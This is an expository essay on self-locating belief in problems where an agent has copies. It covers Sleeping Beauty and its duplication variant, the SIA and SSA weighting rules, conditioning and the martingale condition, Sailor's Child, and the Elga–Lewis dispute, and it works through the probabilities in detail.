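# Reweighted priors, Bayesian conditioning and updateless choice in problems with copies of an agent

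## Copies, evidence and the question about conditioning

Self-locating belief is belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world is like. A traveller can know everything a map shows and still not know where she is on it. This kind of belief is awkward to handle with probability theory when the world may contain several agents who remember and observe exactly the same things. Such an agent cannot tell which of them she is, and the number of them may depend on the fact she is trying to find out.

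Many theories handle the difficulty in two steps. The agent starts from a prior, which gives each possible world a probability before she uses any evidence about herself. She first reweights this prior by multiplying each world's probability by a factor that depends on how many agents the world contains, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. She then updates by ordinary Bayesian conditioning, dropping what new evidence rules out and rescaling the rest. The second step may not be valid after the first, because the number of agents who share her evidence changes as she learns more, so a factor that was right at one moment may be wrong at the next.

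Stuart Armstrong argues in *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* that an agent who has no duplicate in any world should update by ordinary Bayesian conditioning, even if she would have died had the evidence been different. Copies also come up outside philosophy. Barlow (2025) starts *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* with cosmology, where some theories posit many universes with different physical constants. To judge whether our own constants are likely under such a theory, we need to know how observers should reason when their existence and number depend on those constants.

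### The two cases

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all of this beforehand. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. The question is how strongly she should then believe that the coin landed Heads.

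The standard statement of the problem is in Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which credits the name to Robert Stalnaker and the earliest examples to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga adds that the drug need not exist, so long as Beauty believes the researchers' description of the set-up. He answered 1/3, and the philosopher David Lewis replied in 2001 with 1/2. Supporters of the two answers are now called thirders and halfers. The dispute is unsettled, with *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defending 1/2 and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) siding with 1/3. Barlow reports one reviewer's impression that most philosophers are thirders and that publication bias hides this.

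The original case involves memory loss, so one can object that an agent with a damaged memory need not obey the usual rules. To avoid this objection, Armstrong devised a variant without memory loss, called Duplicate Sleeping Beauty. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and the researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, she wakes on Monday in room 1. If it lands Tails, the researchers duplicate her overnight, and on Monday one Beauty wakes in room 1 and the other in room 2. The rooms look the same. On Tuesday each agent learns her room number.

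In this variant, nobody forgets anything and everybody always knows what day it is. The second feature matters because *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) traces the trouble in the original case more to Beauty's ignorance of the time than to her forgetting. Any difficulty that remains for the duplicated Beauty must therefore have another source.

### Worlds, centred worlds and information states

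A world here is a complete history of everything, but it does not specify which agent one is or what time it is. Duplicate Sleeping Beauty has two worlds, Heads and Tails, each with a prior of 1/2. A centred world is a world with one agent and one moment marked as "this one" and "now". Elga takes the notion from earlier work by Lewis. If each day counts as a single moment, the duplicate case has eight centred worlds. Two fall on Sunday, one for each way the coin may land. Monday has three (room 1 under Heads, room 1 under Tails, room 2 under Tails), and Tuesday has three more, with the same rooms and outcomes.

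An information state, written h, is everything an agent remembers and observes at a moment. All the agents and moments that share one information state make up an agent type. The eight centred worlds fall into four types:

| Information state | Agents who have it under Heads | Agents who have it under Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before sleep | 1 | 1 |
| Monday, awake, room unknown | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday, "I am in room 1" | 1 | 1 |
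| Tuesday, "I am in room 2" | 0 | 1 |

Two members of one type can exist in the same world only on Monday. A Beauty who reads "room 1" on Tuesday has only ordinary uncertainty about how the coin landed, because she knows which agent she is either way. On Monday, she also doesn't know whether she is the agent in room 1 or the one in room 2 if the coin landed Tails, and she could not work this out even from a full description of the world.

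The original Sleeping Beauty problem has the same counts as the duplication problem. There is one waking under Heads and two under Tails, all in the same information state, and the two under Tails belong to the same person on different days. A theory based only on these counts must therefore give the same answer on waking in both problems, while one that also considers whether memory loss or duplication produced them can give different answers.

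Halpern uses formal terms for these ideas, taken from the study of computing systems. A run r is a function that assigns a state of the whole system to each time, so it corresponds to a world. A point (r, m) is a run together with a time m. At each point, agent i has a local state, which is her information state. Her information set is the set of all points at which she has that same local state, and it corresponds to an agent type. A point specifies a time for a fixed agent, which is enough for the original problem. With the duplicated Beauties, we also have to specify the copy.

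Centred worlds, which pair a coin outcome with a location, are needed to represent the agent's beliefs. If the only outcomes are Heads and Tails, each with probability 1/2, then no event has probability 1/3, as Barlow points out, and "today is Monday" is not an event. Barlow therefore assigns the agent's probabilities to outcome-location pairs. An outsider needs only the coin outcomes. The axioms of probability do not determine whether the agent's total probability for Heads must equal the outsider's 1/2.

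### Conditioning and the martingale condition

For worlds w and evidence E, Bayes' rule reads

P(w | E) = P(E | w) × P(w) / Σ P(E | v) × P(v),

where the sum runs over all worlds v. The term P(E | w) is the probability of the evidence if w is the actual world. When each world settles every detail, that probability is always 0 or 1, and conditioning amounts to crossing out worlds and rescaling the survivors.

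The martingale condition links today's credence to tomorrow's. It requires that

P(w) = Σ P(e) × P(w | e),

where the sum runs over the observations e that the agent might make next. In words, today's credence equals the average of the credences one expects to have later, each weighted by the chance of coming to have it.

An example adapted from Halpern has no copies in it. Alice tosses two fair coins, and Bob will learn only how the first one landed. His credence in "both Heads" behaves as follows:

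- Conditioning: it starts at 1/4, and becomes 1/2 if the first coin landed Heads and 0 if it landed Tails.
- Martingale condition: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, his credence at the start.

Bob may become more or less confident, but he cannot predict which, because if he could, he should already have changed his confidence.

The sum works because Bob will make exactly one of the two observations. It is less clear that Beauty will do so in Duplicate Sleeping Beauty. From outside, the probability that somebody reads "room 1" on Tuesday is 1, and the probability that somebody reads "room 2" is 1/2. These add up to 3/2 because both happen under Tails, yet each Beauty will read only one number. Armstrong discusses this mismatch in a later forum post, *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*. To apply the martingale condition on Sunday, Beauty needs probabilities for "I will read room 1" and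 "I will read room 2" that sum to 1, and the prior over worlds does not supply them by itself.

### Two rules for counting agents

Most of the literature uses two rules, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) weights each world by the number of agents in it who share one's information state. On Monday there is one such agent under Heads and two under Tails, so SIA gives Heads a probability of 1/3. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) weights each world by the fraction of its agents, within a chosen reference class, who share one's information state. If the class contains only the Beauties who wake, SSA gives Heads a probability of 1/2 on Monday.

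A reference class is the group of which an agent treats herself as a random member. SSA needs one, and its answers can depend on which one is chosen. According to Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), SIA's answers do not depend on the class, provided it includes every situation the agent might be in. Bostrom used the name SIA for a narrower principle, and what most people now call SIA is his SIA combined with SSA.

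### Acts and policies

Beauty's credences alone do not determine what she should do. Suppose someone offers her a bet each time she wakes. She can be nearly certain that any copy of her, given the same offer, will decide as she does. Should she take that into account?

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by its effects. Beauty does not cause the other copy's bet, so she ignores it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it indicates, including what her copies will do, so Beauty counts both bets. Armstrong observes that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal reasoner who uses SIA. An observer who sees only Beauty's bets therefore cannot work out her credence in Heads.

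One can also evaluate her whole plan, or policy, at once. A policy assigns an act, or a chance of each act, to every information state. Copies share an information state, so a policy can make them act differently only by having each draw lots. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected value computed with the prior, before any evidence. To compute it, one must already know how much a gain to one copy counts against a gain to another. In Armstrong's example, it is not obvious that the Monday Beauty would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three.

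### Three separate questions

Disputes about whether an agent with copies "may update as usual" tend to run three things together.

One is conditioning at a single moment. In the original problem, Beauty wakes with some credence in Heads and then learns that it is Monday. Barlow sorts the camps by how that credence changes. The thirder moves from 1/3 to 1/2 and the standard halfer from 1/2 to 2/3, so both condition in the ordinary way from different starting points. A third camp, the double halfers, stay at 1/2 after the news and have to redefine conditioning to do so. Whether conditioning is valid at a moment is therefore a separate question from whether the right answer on waking is 1/3 or 1/2.

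An agent's credences can be coherent on Sunday and coherent on Monday but still not fit together. The thirder gives Heads 1/2 on Sunday while certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday, a consequence that Elga accepted. Her credences within Monday are consistent with conditioning, but the change from Sunday to Monday violates the martingale condition. Much of the dispute is about whether that violation is a defect or just what one should expect when the number of agents changes overnight.

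Another test, for an agent who has a credence in Heads on waking and acts on it, is whether her choices match the policy with the highest ex ante value. Updateless choice means following that policy whatever one has since observed. An agent who chooses this way needs no credence in Heads on waking.

A betting problem from Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, shows how such a match can come about. At each waking Beauty stakes a fraction b of her wealth on Tails at even odds, and her aim is the fastest long-run growth over many repetitions, which means maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. Tails brings two winning bets and Heads one losing bet, so before the experiment she maximises

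1/2 × log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 × log(1 + b),

and the best fraction is b = 1/3. On waking, a thirder who considers only the bet in front of her maximises

1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b),

which is the same function up to scale, so she too stakes a third. A halfer who considers only the bet in front of her would stake nothing, because to her it is an even-odds bet on a fair coin. But let the halfer reason evidentially, so that she counts both of the bets she makes under Tails, and her sum becomes the one that Beauty did before the experiment. She stakes a third as well. The match with the best policy depends on the credence and the decision theory jointly, and neither 1/3 nor 1/2 secures it alone.

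## Reweighting the prior once and then conditioning

SIA and SSA both turn a prior over worlds into a prior over centred worlds, and they differ only in how much weight they give each agent. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, covers both with one formula. Let μ(i) be the weight of agent i, who lives in world w. The prior credence that one is agent i is

P(w) × μ(i) / E,

where E is the sum of P(v) × μ(j) over every agent j in every world v. Dividing by E makes the credences add up to 1. Someone in information state h then keeps only the agents who are in that state and rescales.

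Under SIA every agent has weight 1. If n_h(w) is the number of agents in w who are in state h, the credence in w becomes

P(w | h) = P(w) × n_h(w) / Σ P(v) × n_h(v).

Under SSA each member of the reference class has weight 1/N(w), where N(w) is the number of members in w, and everyone else has weight 0. For an h that only members of the class can have, the credence becomes

P(w | h) = P(w) × [n_h(w) / N(w)] / Σ P(v) × [n_h(v) / N(v)].

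The SSA weights within a populated world always sum to 1. The SIA weights in a world with two agents sum to 2, so they cannot be the probabilities of being one agent or the other given that world. Gunter deliberately allows this, along with finer distinctions such as giving a sleeping human a lower weight than a waking one. On this account, the choice of μ is the only part of the theory that does not follow from the laws of probability.

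Barlow derives the SIA weights from two principles. The first is indifference. If Beauty learns on Monday that the coin landed Tails, she should think the two rooms equally likely. The second is that if an outsider telephones room 1 and Beauty answers, knowing that she is in room 1, they should give Heads the same probability, because they have the same information about the coin. That probability is still 1/2, since the outsider knew that someone would answer in room 1 however the coin landed. So "Heads, room 1" is as likely as "Tails, room 1", which by indifference is as likely as "Tails, room 2", and each has probability 1/3.

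Barlow proves that, under mild technical conditions, only the SIA measure satisfies both principles. If X is the number of observers, this measure gives any fact F about the world the probability E(1_F × X) / E(X), the expected number of observers in worlds where F holds divided by the expected number overall. A third principle says that an observer's credence in F should equal the outsider's credence given that at least one observer exists. No measure satisfies all three principles unless the number of observers is the same in every world that has any. Halfers keep the third principle and give up the agreement over the telephone.

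### Learning one thing after another

Once the weights are in place, the agent has an ordinary probability distribution over a list of centred worlds. News crosses entries off the list. Suppose she learns A and then B, and wants her credence in C. After A, the credence in "B and C" is P(A and B and C) / P(A), and the credence in B is P(A and B) / P(A). Conditioning on B divides the one by the other, P(A) cancels, and what remains is

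P(A and B and C) / P(A and B).

She would have reached the same figure by learning B first, or both at once. This holds even though the entries on the list are centred worlds.

The list must stay the same as new evidence arrives. In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, it stays the same from Monday to Tuesday because each Monday agent becomes exactly one Tuesday agent, so the same three entries work for both days. There is no such matching from Sunday to Monday, since one agent may become two. With the woken Beauties as the reference class, the two rules start Monday as follows.

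| Agent | SIA weight | SIA credence | SSA weight | SSA credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, room 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

On Tuesday Beauty reads "room 1" and crosses off the last row. Under SIA the two remaining entries are equal, and Heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under SSA they stand at 1/2 and 1/4, and Heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Had she read "room 2", Heads would have dropped to 0 under either rule. Both pass the martingale test across this step:

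- SIA: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.
- SSA: 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2.

On Tuesday, SIA satisfies a condition that Armstrong calls Simple Bayes, and SSA violates it. Under this condition, when no world contains two agents in one's own state, one should take the original prior and condition on "an agent in my state exists". An agent who has read "room 1" exists under both Heads and Tails, so Simple Bayes gives 1/2, as does SIA. SSA gives 2/3, which *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* counts as a breach of Simple Bayes but not of Bayes' rule.

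A halfer can defend 2/3 without any special theory. Suppose a single person goes to room 1 if the coin lands Heads and to a room chosen at random if it lands Tails. If she finds herself in room 1, she should give Heads 2/3, and the halfer thinks it makes no difference if someone else is in the other room. The thirder replies that no one was assigned a room at random, and that under Tails somebody was bound to read "room 1". Armstrong describes SIA as compensating in advance. It doubles the weight of the Tails world on Monday, so that the halving on Tuesday, when Beauty discovers which of the two agents she is, restores that world's original weight.

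### Entering the count once

A Beauty who follows SIA and has read "room 1" can reach her credence by two routes. She can take Monday's credences of 1/3 and 2/3 and condition them. Under Heads she was certain to be in room 1 and under Tails the chance was 1/2, so the products are 1/3 and 1/3 and Heads gets 1/2. Or she can go back to the original prior and count afresh. One agent has read "room 1" in each world, so Heads again gets 1/2. The routes agree in general. Writing h for the earlier state and h′ for the later one,

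P(w) × n_h(w) × [n_h′(w) / n_h(w)] = P(w) × n_h′(w).

The left side weights the world by the old count and then conditions on being one of those who get the news, while the right side weights it by the new count alone.

She must not combine the routes. If she treats Monday's 1/3 and 2/3 as a fresh prior and counts again on Tuesday, she multiplies both by 1 and leaves Heads at 1/3, as if "room 1" were no evidence. If she counts a second time on Monday, without having learned anything new, the weights become 1/3 × 1 and 2/3 × 2, and Heads falls to 1/5. A third count, again with no new evidence, would lower it to 1/9.

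For SSA, the cancellation also requires that the reference class stay the same. If Beauty redraws the class on Tuesday to include only agents who have read "room 1", each world has one member. Counting afresh from the prior then gives Heads a probability of 1/2, whereas conditioning gave 2/3.

If she always redraws the class to include only agents in exactly her own state, then n_h(w)/N(w) equals 1 in every world that contains such an agent. Her evidence can eliminate worlds but can't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. Gunter thinks this disqualifies the narrow class. Suppose one universe is full of living observers, and another is lifeless but so large that chance fluctuations occasionally produce a mind, called a Boltzmann brain. A few of these minds will have exactly our experiences. Our evidence therefore eliminates neither universe, and the orderly world we seem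 to see is no evidence for the first over the second.

### When nobody has a duplicate

If no world contains two agents in state h, then n_h(w) is always 0 or 1. Multiplying the prior by it keeps the worlds that contain such an agent and deletes the rest, as ordinary conditioning does. Armstrong concludes that without duplicates SIA adds nothing to Bayes' rule. An outsider who learned that the agent exists would make the same update.

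That leaves open whether the update is correct. Armstrong has in mind people who say that because we could not have observed a nuclear war that killed us, our survival tells us little about how dangerous the Cold War was. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, one giving us a 90% chance of surviving and the other 10%. Given that we survived, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the safer hypothesis to 9/10, while someone who discounts survival completely leaves it at 1/2.

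His answer starts with a traveller who takes one of two roads through a wood and comes out safely. She knows that someone may have tampered with one of the roads. The tampering is a lethal trap in one version, a roadblock in another and a coat of fluorescent pink paint in a third. The chance of tampering is 1/2, and either road is equally likely to be the target. Before she leaves, her credences are 1/2 for no tampering, 1/4 for tampering on her own road and 1/4 for tampering on the other. When she comes out with no memory of anything odd, she rules out tampering on her own road, and her credences become 2/3 for no tampering and 1/3 for tampering on the other road. Armstrong holds that these numbers are right in all three versions.

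To show this for the trap, Armstrong supposes that death takes a little time. The traveller sets out at eight and would reach the tampered spot at ten. A traveller on the trapped road is still alive at ten and knows that she has found the trap. Both versions of her are alive then, so the traveller on the clear road updates in the ordinary way, as she would on seeing no paint. She sees no further evidence about the roads between ten and noon. Armstrong argues that the other traveller's death in that interval gives her no reason to revise her probabilities.

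The argument depends on treating a counterfactual death like a counterfactual observation. Armstrong defends this by arguing that otherwise the traveller's credence ten years later would depend on whether the trap had been visible from the previous bend, or on how long neurons go on working in an explosion. If the injuries took five days to kill, she would hold the ordinary odds for five days and then change them when her other self would have died.

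A case with a coin puts more pressure on the assumption. If the coin lands Heads, someone kills Rory with probability 3/4 before she can learn the result. If it lands Tails, she lives. The chance of Tails is 1/2 and the chance of Heads with survival is 1/8, so a surviving Rory gives Tails 4/5. Beforehand she gives it 1/2, yet she knows that any credence she will have afterwards is 4/5. Armstrong's remedy is to enter her death in the sum as one more possible history, one in which the coin certainly landed Heads:

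5/8 × 4/5 + 3/8 × 0 = 1/2.

Nobody ever holds the credence of 0 in that sum. An opponent may therefore insist on averaging only the credences that someone will have, which gives 4/5. But she would then have to either give a fair coin a 4/5 chance of Tails before the toss or stay at 1/2 after surviving, when everyone else who hears of her survival moves to 4/5. Both seem worse than including the 0. Armstrong concedes that betting arguments cannot settle the matter directly, since in one branch nobody is left to lose the money. He thinks an accuracy argument due to Joyce does work here, since an agent who departs from Bayes' rule can end up less accurate than some rival in every branch. But he sets that argument aside too, because it misses the core of the intuition, and rests his case on the roads.

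The argument is weaker for people who would otherwise never have lived. Armstrong extends it backwards from 27 October 1962, when Vasily Arkhipov stopped a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. Had it fired, some people would still have been alive the next day to know that a war had begun, so those who saw no war could update in the ordinary way. Someone born later cannot rationally disagree with them, by Aumann's theorem that rational agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. Armstrong repeats this step for earlier generations, back to the first creature that could reason. For the time before that creature, he imagines a machine in orbit that watches and updates, and then only a recording that might have survived. A sceptic can refuse to defer to such an outsider, much as the halfer refuses to agree with the caller in Barlow's telephone example.

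### Sailor's Child

A well-known problem isolates this last disagreement. A sailor has one partner in Amsterdam and another in Boston. He tosses a fair coin. On Heads he has a child with one of them, chosen at random, and on Tails he has a child with each. A woman in Boston knows all this and that she is the sailor's child. What probability should she assign to Heads?

The sailor's child in Boston has no duplicate, because a half-sibling would live in Amsterdam. The worlds are "Heads, child in Boston" (1/4), "Heads, child in Amsterdam" (1/4) and Tails (1/2). Her existence rules out the second. Ordinary conditioning leaves weights of 1/4 for Heads and 1/2 for Tails, so the probability of Tails is 2/3, and SIA gives the same answer. SSA, with the sailor's children as the reference class, halves the weight of the Tails world, so the probability of Tails is 1/2. SIA and SSA can therefore give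 different answers even when everybody knows exactly who she is.

Armstrong compares the child with two outsiders. The first searches Boston and finds a child of the sailor, so her credence in Tails is 2/3. The second asks a friend to search both cities and introduce her to one child, picked at random if there are two. She meets the child from Boston, and her credence in Tails stays at 1/2. The child can agree with each outsider. Her credence starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/2 if the friend picks her, because being picked was certain under Heads but had a chance of 1/2 under Tails.

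The remaining dispute is whether finding that one exists is like the first outsider's search or the friend's pick. Armstrong says it is like the search. Under SSA, it is like a pick from among those who exist in any case. The road argument does not directly settle the dispute, because an unborn child has no moment corresponding to ten o'clock when she could notice that she will not be born.

Armstrong also shows how a believer in SSA can accept everything he says about updating. The believer divides each world's prior by the number of observers in it, discards worlds with no observers, rescales, and then conditions as usual. In Sailor's Child, the division reduces the Tails world from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as each of the other two worlds, and rescaling gives each 1/3. The woman in Boston then eliminates one of the three worlds and gives Tails 1/2, as SSA requires. The argument for ordinary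 conditioning therefore cannot refute SSA, but it does show a drawback of writing SSA as a prior, which is that a fair coin gets a credence of 1/3 of landing Tails.

Armstrong thinks the familiar objections to SIA also depend mostly on the choice of prior. Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher is certain, without any experiment, that the more populous of two theories of the universe is true. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and we give prior probability 1/2 to the theory that all of them have life and 1/2 to the theory that exactly one does. Finding life on our own planet then favours the first theory by a trillion to one. But the second theory comprises a trillion different worlds, one for each planet that might have life, and the prior made each of them a trillion times less likely than the world where every planet has life. If all these worlds had equal prior probability, the same observation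 would leave the two theories equally likely.

With other priors the effect shrinks or reverses. If each planet independently has a 1/2 chance of life, learning that ours has it raises the expected number of inhabited planets by only 1/2. In another of Armstrong's examples, one theory predicts a hundred billion inhabited worlds, while another predicts a million but makes life on a planet like ours more likely. The update cuts the expected number of inhabited worlds from about fifty billion to about ten billion.

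### When the weights have no finite sum

Reweighting followed by conditioning presupposes that the weights can be rescaled. Suppose the number N of agents who share one's state is a power of two, with

P(N = 2^k) = 2^−k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

These probabilities sum to 1, and every world has finitely many agents. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of agents, so world k gets a weight of 2^k × 2^−k = 1. The weights sum to infinity, so they cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Capping the population at 2^K does not help much, because each of the K remaining worlds then gets credence 1/K, which shrinks towards 0 as the cap rises.

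The problem arises because the expected number of agents is infinite under this prior. With P(N = 2^k) = 2 × 3^−k instead, the expected number is 4, and SIA gives world k a credence of (1/2) × (2/3)^k. Barlow notes that most of his arguments carry over to infinitely many locations if the expected number of observers is finite. SSA works with either prior, and leaves the prior unchanged if all the agents in the reference class share one state.

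SIA also gives no ratio between two worlds that each contain infinitely many agents in state h. If every possible observation occurs infinitely often in every world, no observation can shift credence between worlds. Armstrong suspects that every possible observation does occur infinitely often in our universe if it is infinite and random at small scales. SIA's weights can also depend on differences that nobody can detect. If one world contains a thousand exact, causally disconnected copies of another, SIA favours it by a thousand to one, although every agent would see the same things in both.

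Gunter proposes counting agents per unit of volume. The method divides the number of agents inside a ball around any point by the ball's volume. If this ratio converges as the ball grows, the limit can replace the count. In a universe of alternating empty and populated rings, each with the same volume as the region it encloses, the ratio instead swings forever between about 1/3 and 2/3. The method also needs a common measure of volume across universes that may differ in particle size or number of dimensions.

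### Mass SIA and distributional SIA

Armstrong's simplest repair, which he calls mass SIA, replaces the number of agents in each world w with a total mass m(w) and a distribution over the agents one might be in that world. The reweighted prior is P(w) × m(w), and one then conditions as usual on which agent one is. Counting SIA is the special case where the distribution is uniform and m(w) is the number of agents. The masses can take any values that keep the sum of P(w) × m(w) finite, and bounded masses always do. Armstrong rejects this repair as a way of giving up, because choosing the masses already determines the answer.

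Distributional SIA computes the mass from the distribution. It sorts the agents in w into categories, such as "room 1" and "room 2", and gives category c a share a_w(c), with the shares in each world summing to 1. Suppose an agent is about to learn her category. With probability a_w(c) the answer will be c, and that answer had probability a_w(c), so the average probability of the answer she gets is

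S(w) = Σ a_w(c)².

Distributional SIA compensates for this loss in advance by reweighting the prior from P(w) to P(w) / S(w). With n equal categories, S(w) is 1/n, so the rule multiplies the prior by n and gives the same result as counting.

Armstrong applies it to an infinite version of Sleeping Beauty. There are infinitely many galaxies, each with two rooms. On Heads there is a Beauty in every room 1, and on Tails there is one in every room. Counting Beauties gives infinity in both cases. With rooms as the categories, S is 1 for Heads and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for Tails, so the factors are 1 and 2, and Heads gets 1/3, as in the finite problem. This answer depends on pairing the rooms galaxy by galaxy, and that pairing comes from the person who sets up the problem, not from the infinite population.

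Unequal shares have another drawback. In a small example, Heads has one category, c1, and Tails has three, with shares of 1/2 for c1 and 1/4 each for c2 and c3. The agent learns that she is in c1.

- Reweighting first: S for Tails is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, so the factor is 8/3. The news then multiplies it by 1/2, which gives 4/3 against 1 for Heads. Heads gets 3/7.
- Learning first: only c1 is left in either world, so both factors are 1. Heads gets 1/2.

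Counting SIA gives the same answer by either route, as the cancellation of n_h(w) showed. Distributional SIA does not, so one must also specify when to reweight, a time Armstrong calls the anchor. He considers this requirement a weakness, and suggests the start or end of the agents' histories as natural choices. He also proves that the discrepancy averages out within each world. In the example, the ratio of early weight to late weight is 4/3 if the agent is in c1 and 2/3 if she is in c2 or c3. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the average ratio is 1. Once the anchor is fixed, the order of later evidence does not affect the result.

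The distributional rule always gives a single world a finite factor, but the sum over worlds can still diverge. If the 2^k agents in the earlier example count as equal categories, the weights are again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Armstrong suggests either allowing only finitely many categories in total, perhaps on physical grounds, or requiring that in every world some category has a share of at least ε. Under the second option, S(w) is at least ε², so no factor exceeds 1/ε². He points out that such priors can approximate any other prior as ε shrinks. In the diverging example, though, the credences shift towards ever larger worlds as ε shrinks and do not approach a limiting distribution.

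Finally, the credences depend on the choice of categories. To stop undetectable differences from affecting credences, Armstrong considers putting two agents in one category whenever they will make the same observations throughout their lives. A thousand disconnected copies of a world then get no more weight than one. In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, this rule would make Beauty's credence on Monday about a coin that has already landed depend on what the researchers plan to tell her later. If they will reveal the room numbers on Tuesday, Tails contains two different histories and, with equal shares for the two, Heads gets 1/3 on Monday. If they will never reveal them, and the two lives never differ in any other way, Tails contains one history and Heads gets 1/2.

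## Carrying credences across time and duplication

On Sunday, Beauty assigns probability 1/2 to each of two centred worlds, "Heads, and it is Sunday" and "Tails, and it is Sunday". When she wakes, she learns that it is Monday. She cannot condition on this, because on Sunday she gave "it is Monday" probability zero, and conditioning would require her to divide by that probability.

Anyone who watches a clock go from 12:00 to 12:01 meets the same obstacle. In Halpern's general version, the points an agent considers possible now and those she considers possible a moment later are either the same or have none in common. Her credences don't change if the points are the same, and conditioning cannot take her from one set to the other if they have none in common. She needs a further rule to carry her credences forward in time before she can condition on what she observes.

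### Rules for moving credence forward

Halpern considers only facts that hold for a whole run, such as how the coin lands. He proves that an agent updates her credences in these facts by conditioning on the set of runs her new information leaves open, provided that she never forgets anything and that she divides each run's probability among the moments in it that she cannot tell apart. The first condition is necessary because someone who sees a coin land Heads and later forgets it goes from a credence of 1 back to 1/2, and conditioning never lowers a credence of 1.

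Titelbaum makes this loss of certainty central in *Quitting Certainties* (2013). Conditioning has trouble with both forgetting and the passage of time, because in each case the agent stops being certain of something, such as that it is Sunday. His framework takes her certainties at each moment as given, lets her lose them as well as gain them, and derives the constraints this places on her other credences. It gives the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* (2015) objects that an earlier statement of the theory gives the halfer answer after a very slight change to the puzzle.

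The rule Schwarz defends in *Changing minds in a changing world* is closest to everyday practice. Before conditioning, the agent moves the "now" of each centred world forward to the next time information arrives, so a belief that it is Sunday becomes a belief that it is Monday. The length of this shift may differ between worlds.

An example in Schwarz's *Belief update* shows why an agent must take the interval from her earlier beliefs. A patient about to go into a coma is 90% confident that it will last a week and 10% confident that it will last a day. She knows that when she wakes she will feel as if only a day or two had passed, however long the coma lasted. She should ignore the feeling and stay 90% confident of a week. Suppose she instead moves her credences forward by the interval that seems to have passed, with 90% on one day and 1% on a week. "Awake after a week" then gets 0.9 × 0.01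 = 0.009, while "awake after a day" gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Conditioning on being newly awake leaves her about 91% confident that the coma lasted a day.

### When one agent has two successors

Schwarz's shift works only if each centred world has a single next point. In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, "Tails, and it is Sunday" has two next points, one in each room. *Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2014) addresses this case, which also matters for the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which observers branch.

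Beauty can divide the probability of Tails between the two successors, as SSA does with the woken Beauties as its reference class, and Heads stays at 1/2. Or she can give each successor the whole 1/2 and rescale, as SIA does, and Heads falls to 1/3. Halpern states both rules for a coin that lands Heads with any probability β. Dividing leaves Heads at β, while giving each successor the whole probability of Tails lowers Heads to β/(2 − β). The two rules agree whenever every world the agent considers possible contains the same number of moments that she cannot tell apart. Dividing leaves Heads at β even if the shares are unequal, so the halfer's answer does not depend on the two rooms being equally likely.

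Halpern shows how much the other rule can change an agent's credences. Suppose Heads has probability 0.99, and the researchers wake Beauty once on Heads and 9,900 times on Tails. Under this rule, she goes to sleep almost certain of Heads and wakes up 99% confident of Tails, even though she knew she would wake either way.

One might hope that an appeal to accuracy would settle the choice. Schwarz tried this in 2025, as Ackermans (2026) explains in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. On Sunday, Beauty picks the credence that she expects to be most accurate later, and she must decide how to score two successors. Let x be her later credence in Heads, and let the penalty be the squared distance from the truth. If she averages over the successors within a world, the expected penalty is

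1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²,

which is smallest at x = 1/2. If she adds the successors' penalties together, it is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²,

which is smallest at x = 1/3. Schwarz prefers the average. The disagreement then becomes one about whether two mistaken Beauties are worse than one.

### Elga's argument and Lewis's reply

Elga argued for 1/3 without using long-run frequencies or bets. His argument concerns the original problem, in which Beauty may wake on Monday under Heads, on Monday under Tails or on Tuesday under Tails. It has four premises:

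1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two wakings seem the same to her and the same facts about the world hold on both days.
2. Her credence on waking should not depend on whether the researchers toss the coin before Monday's waking or after it, since they will wake her on Monday in any case.
3. If they toss it afterwards and she learns that it is Monday, she should give Heads 1/2, because it is a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.
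4. The credence she should have after learning something is the credence she now has conditional on it.

Premises 1 and 4 make the two Tails wakings equally likely. Premises 2, 3 and 4 make the Heads waking as likely as the Monday waking under Tails. All three wakings are therefore equally likely, so Heads has probability 1/3.

Lewis replies that Beauty should still give Heads 1/2 when she wakes. She gave it 1/2 on Sunday, and he holds that only new evidence bearing on the coin should change that. Waking up is not such evidence, he argues, since she knew all along that she would wake.

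Lewis accepts Elga's first and fourth premises, so his Beauty assigns credence 1/2 to the Heads waking and 1/4 to each Tails waking. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and her credence in Heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. In the version where the coin is tossed after the Monday waking, she could toss it herself and would be 2/3 confident that it will land Heads.

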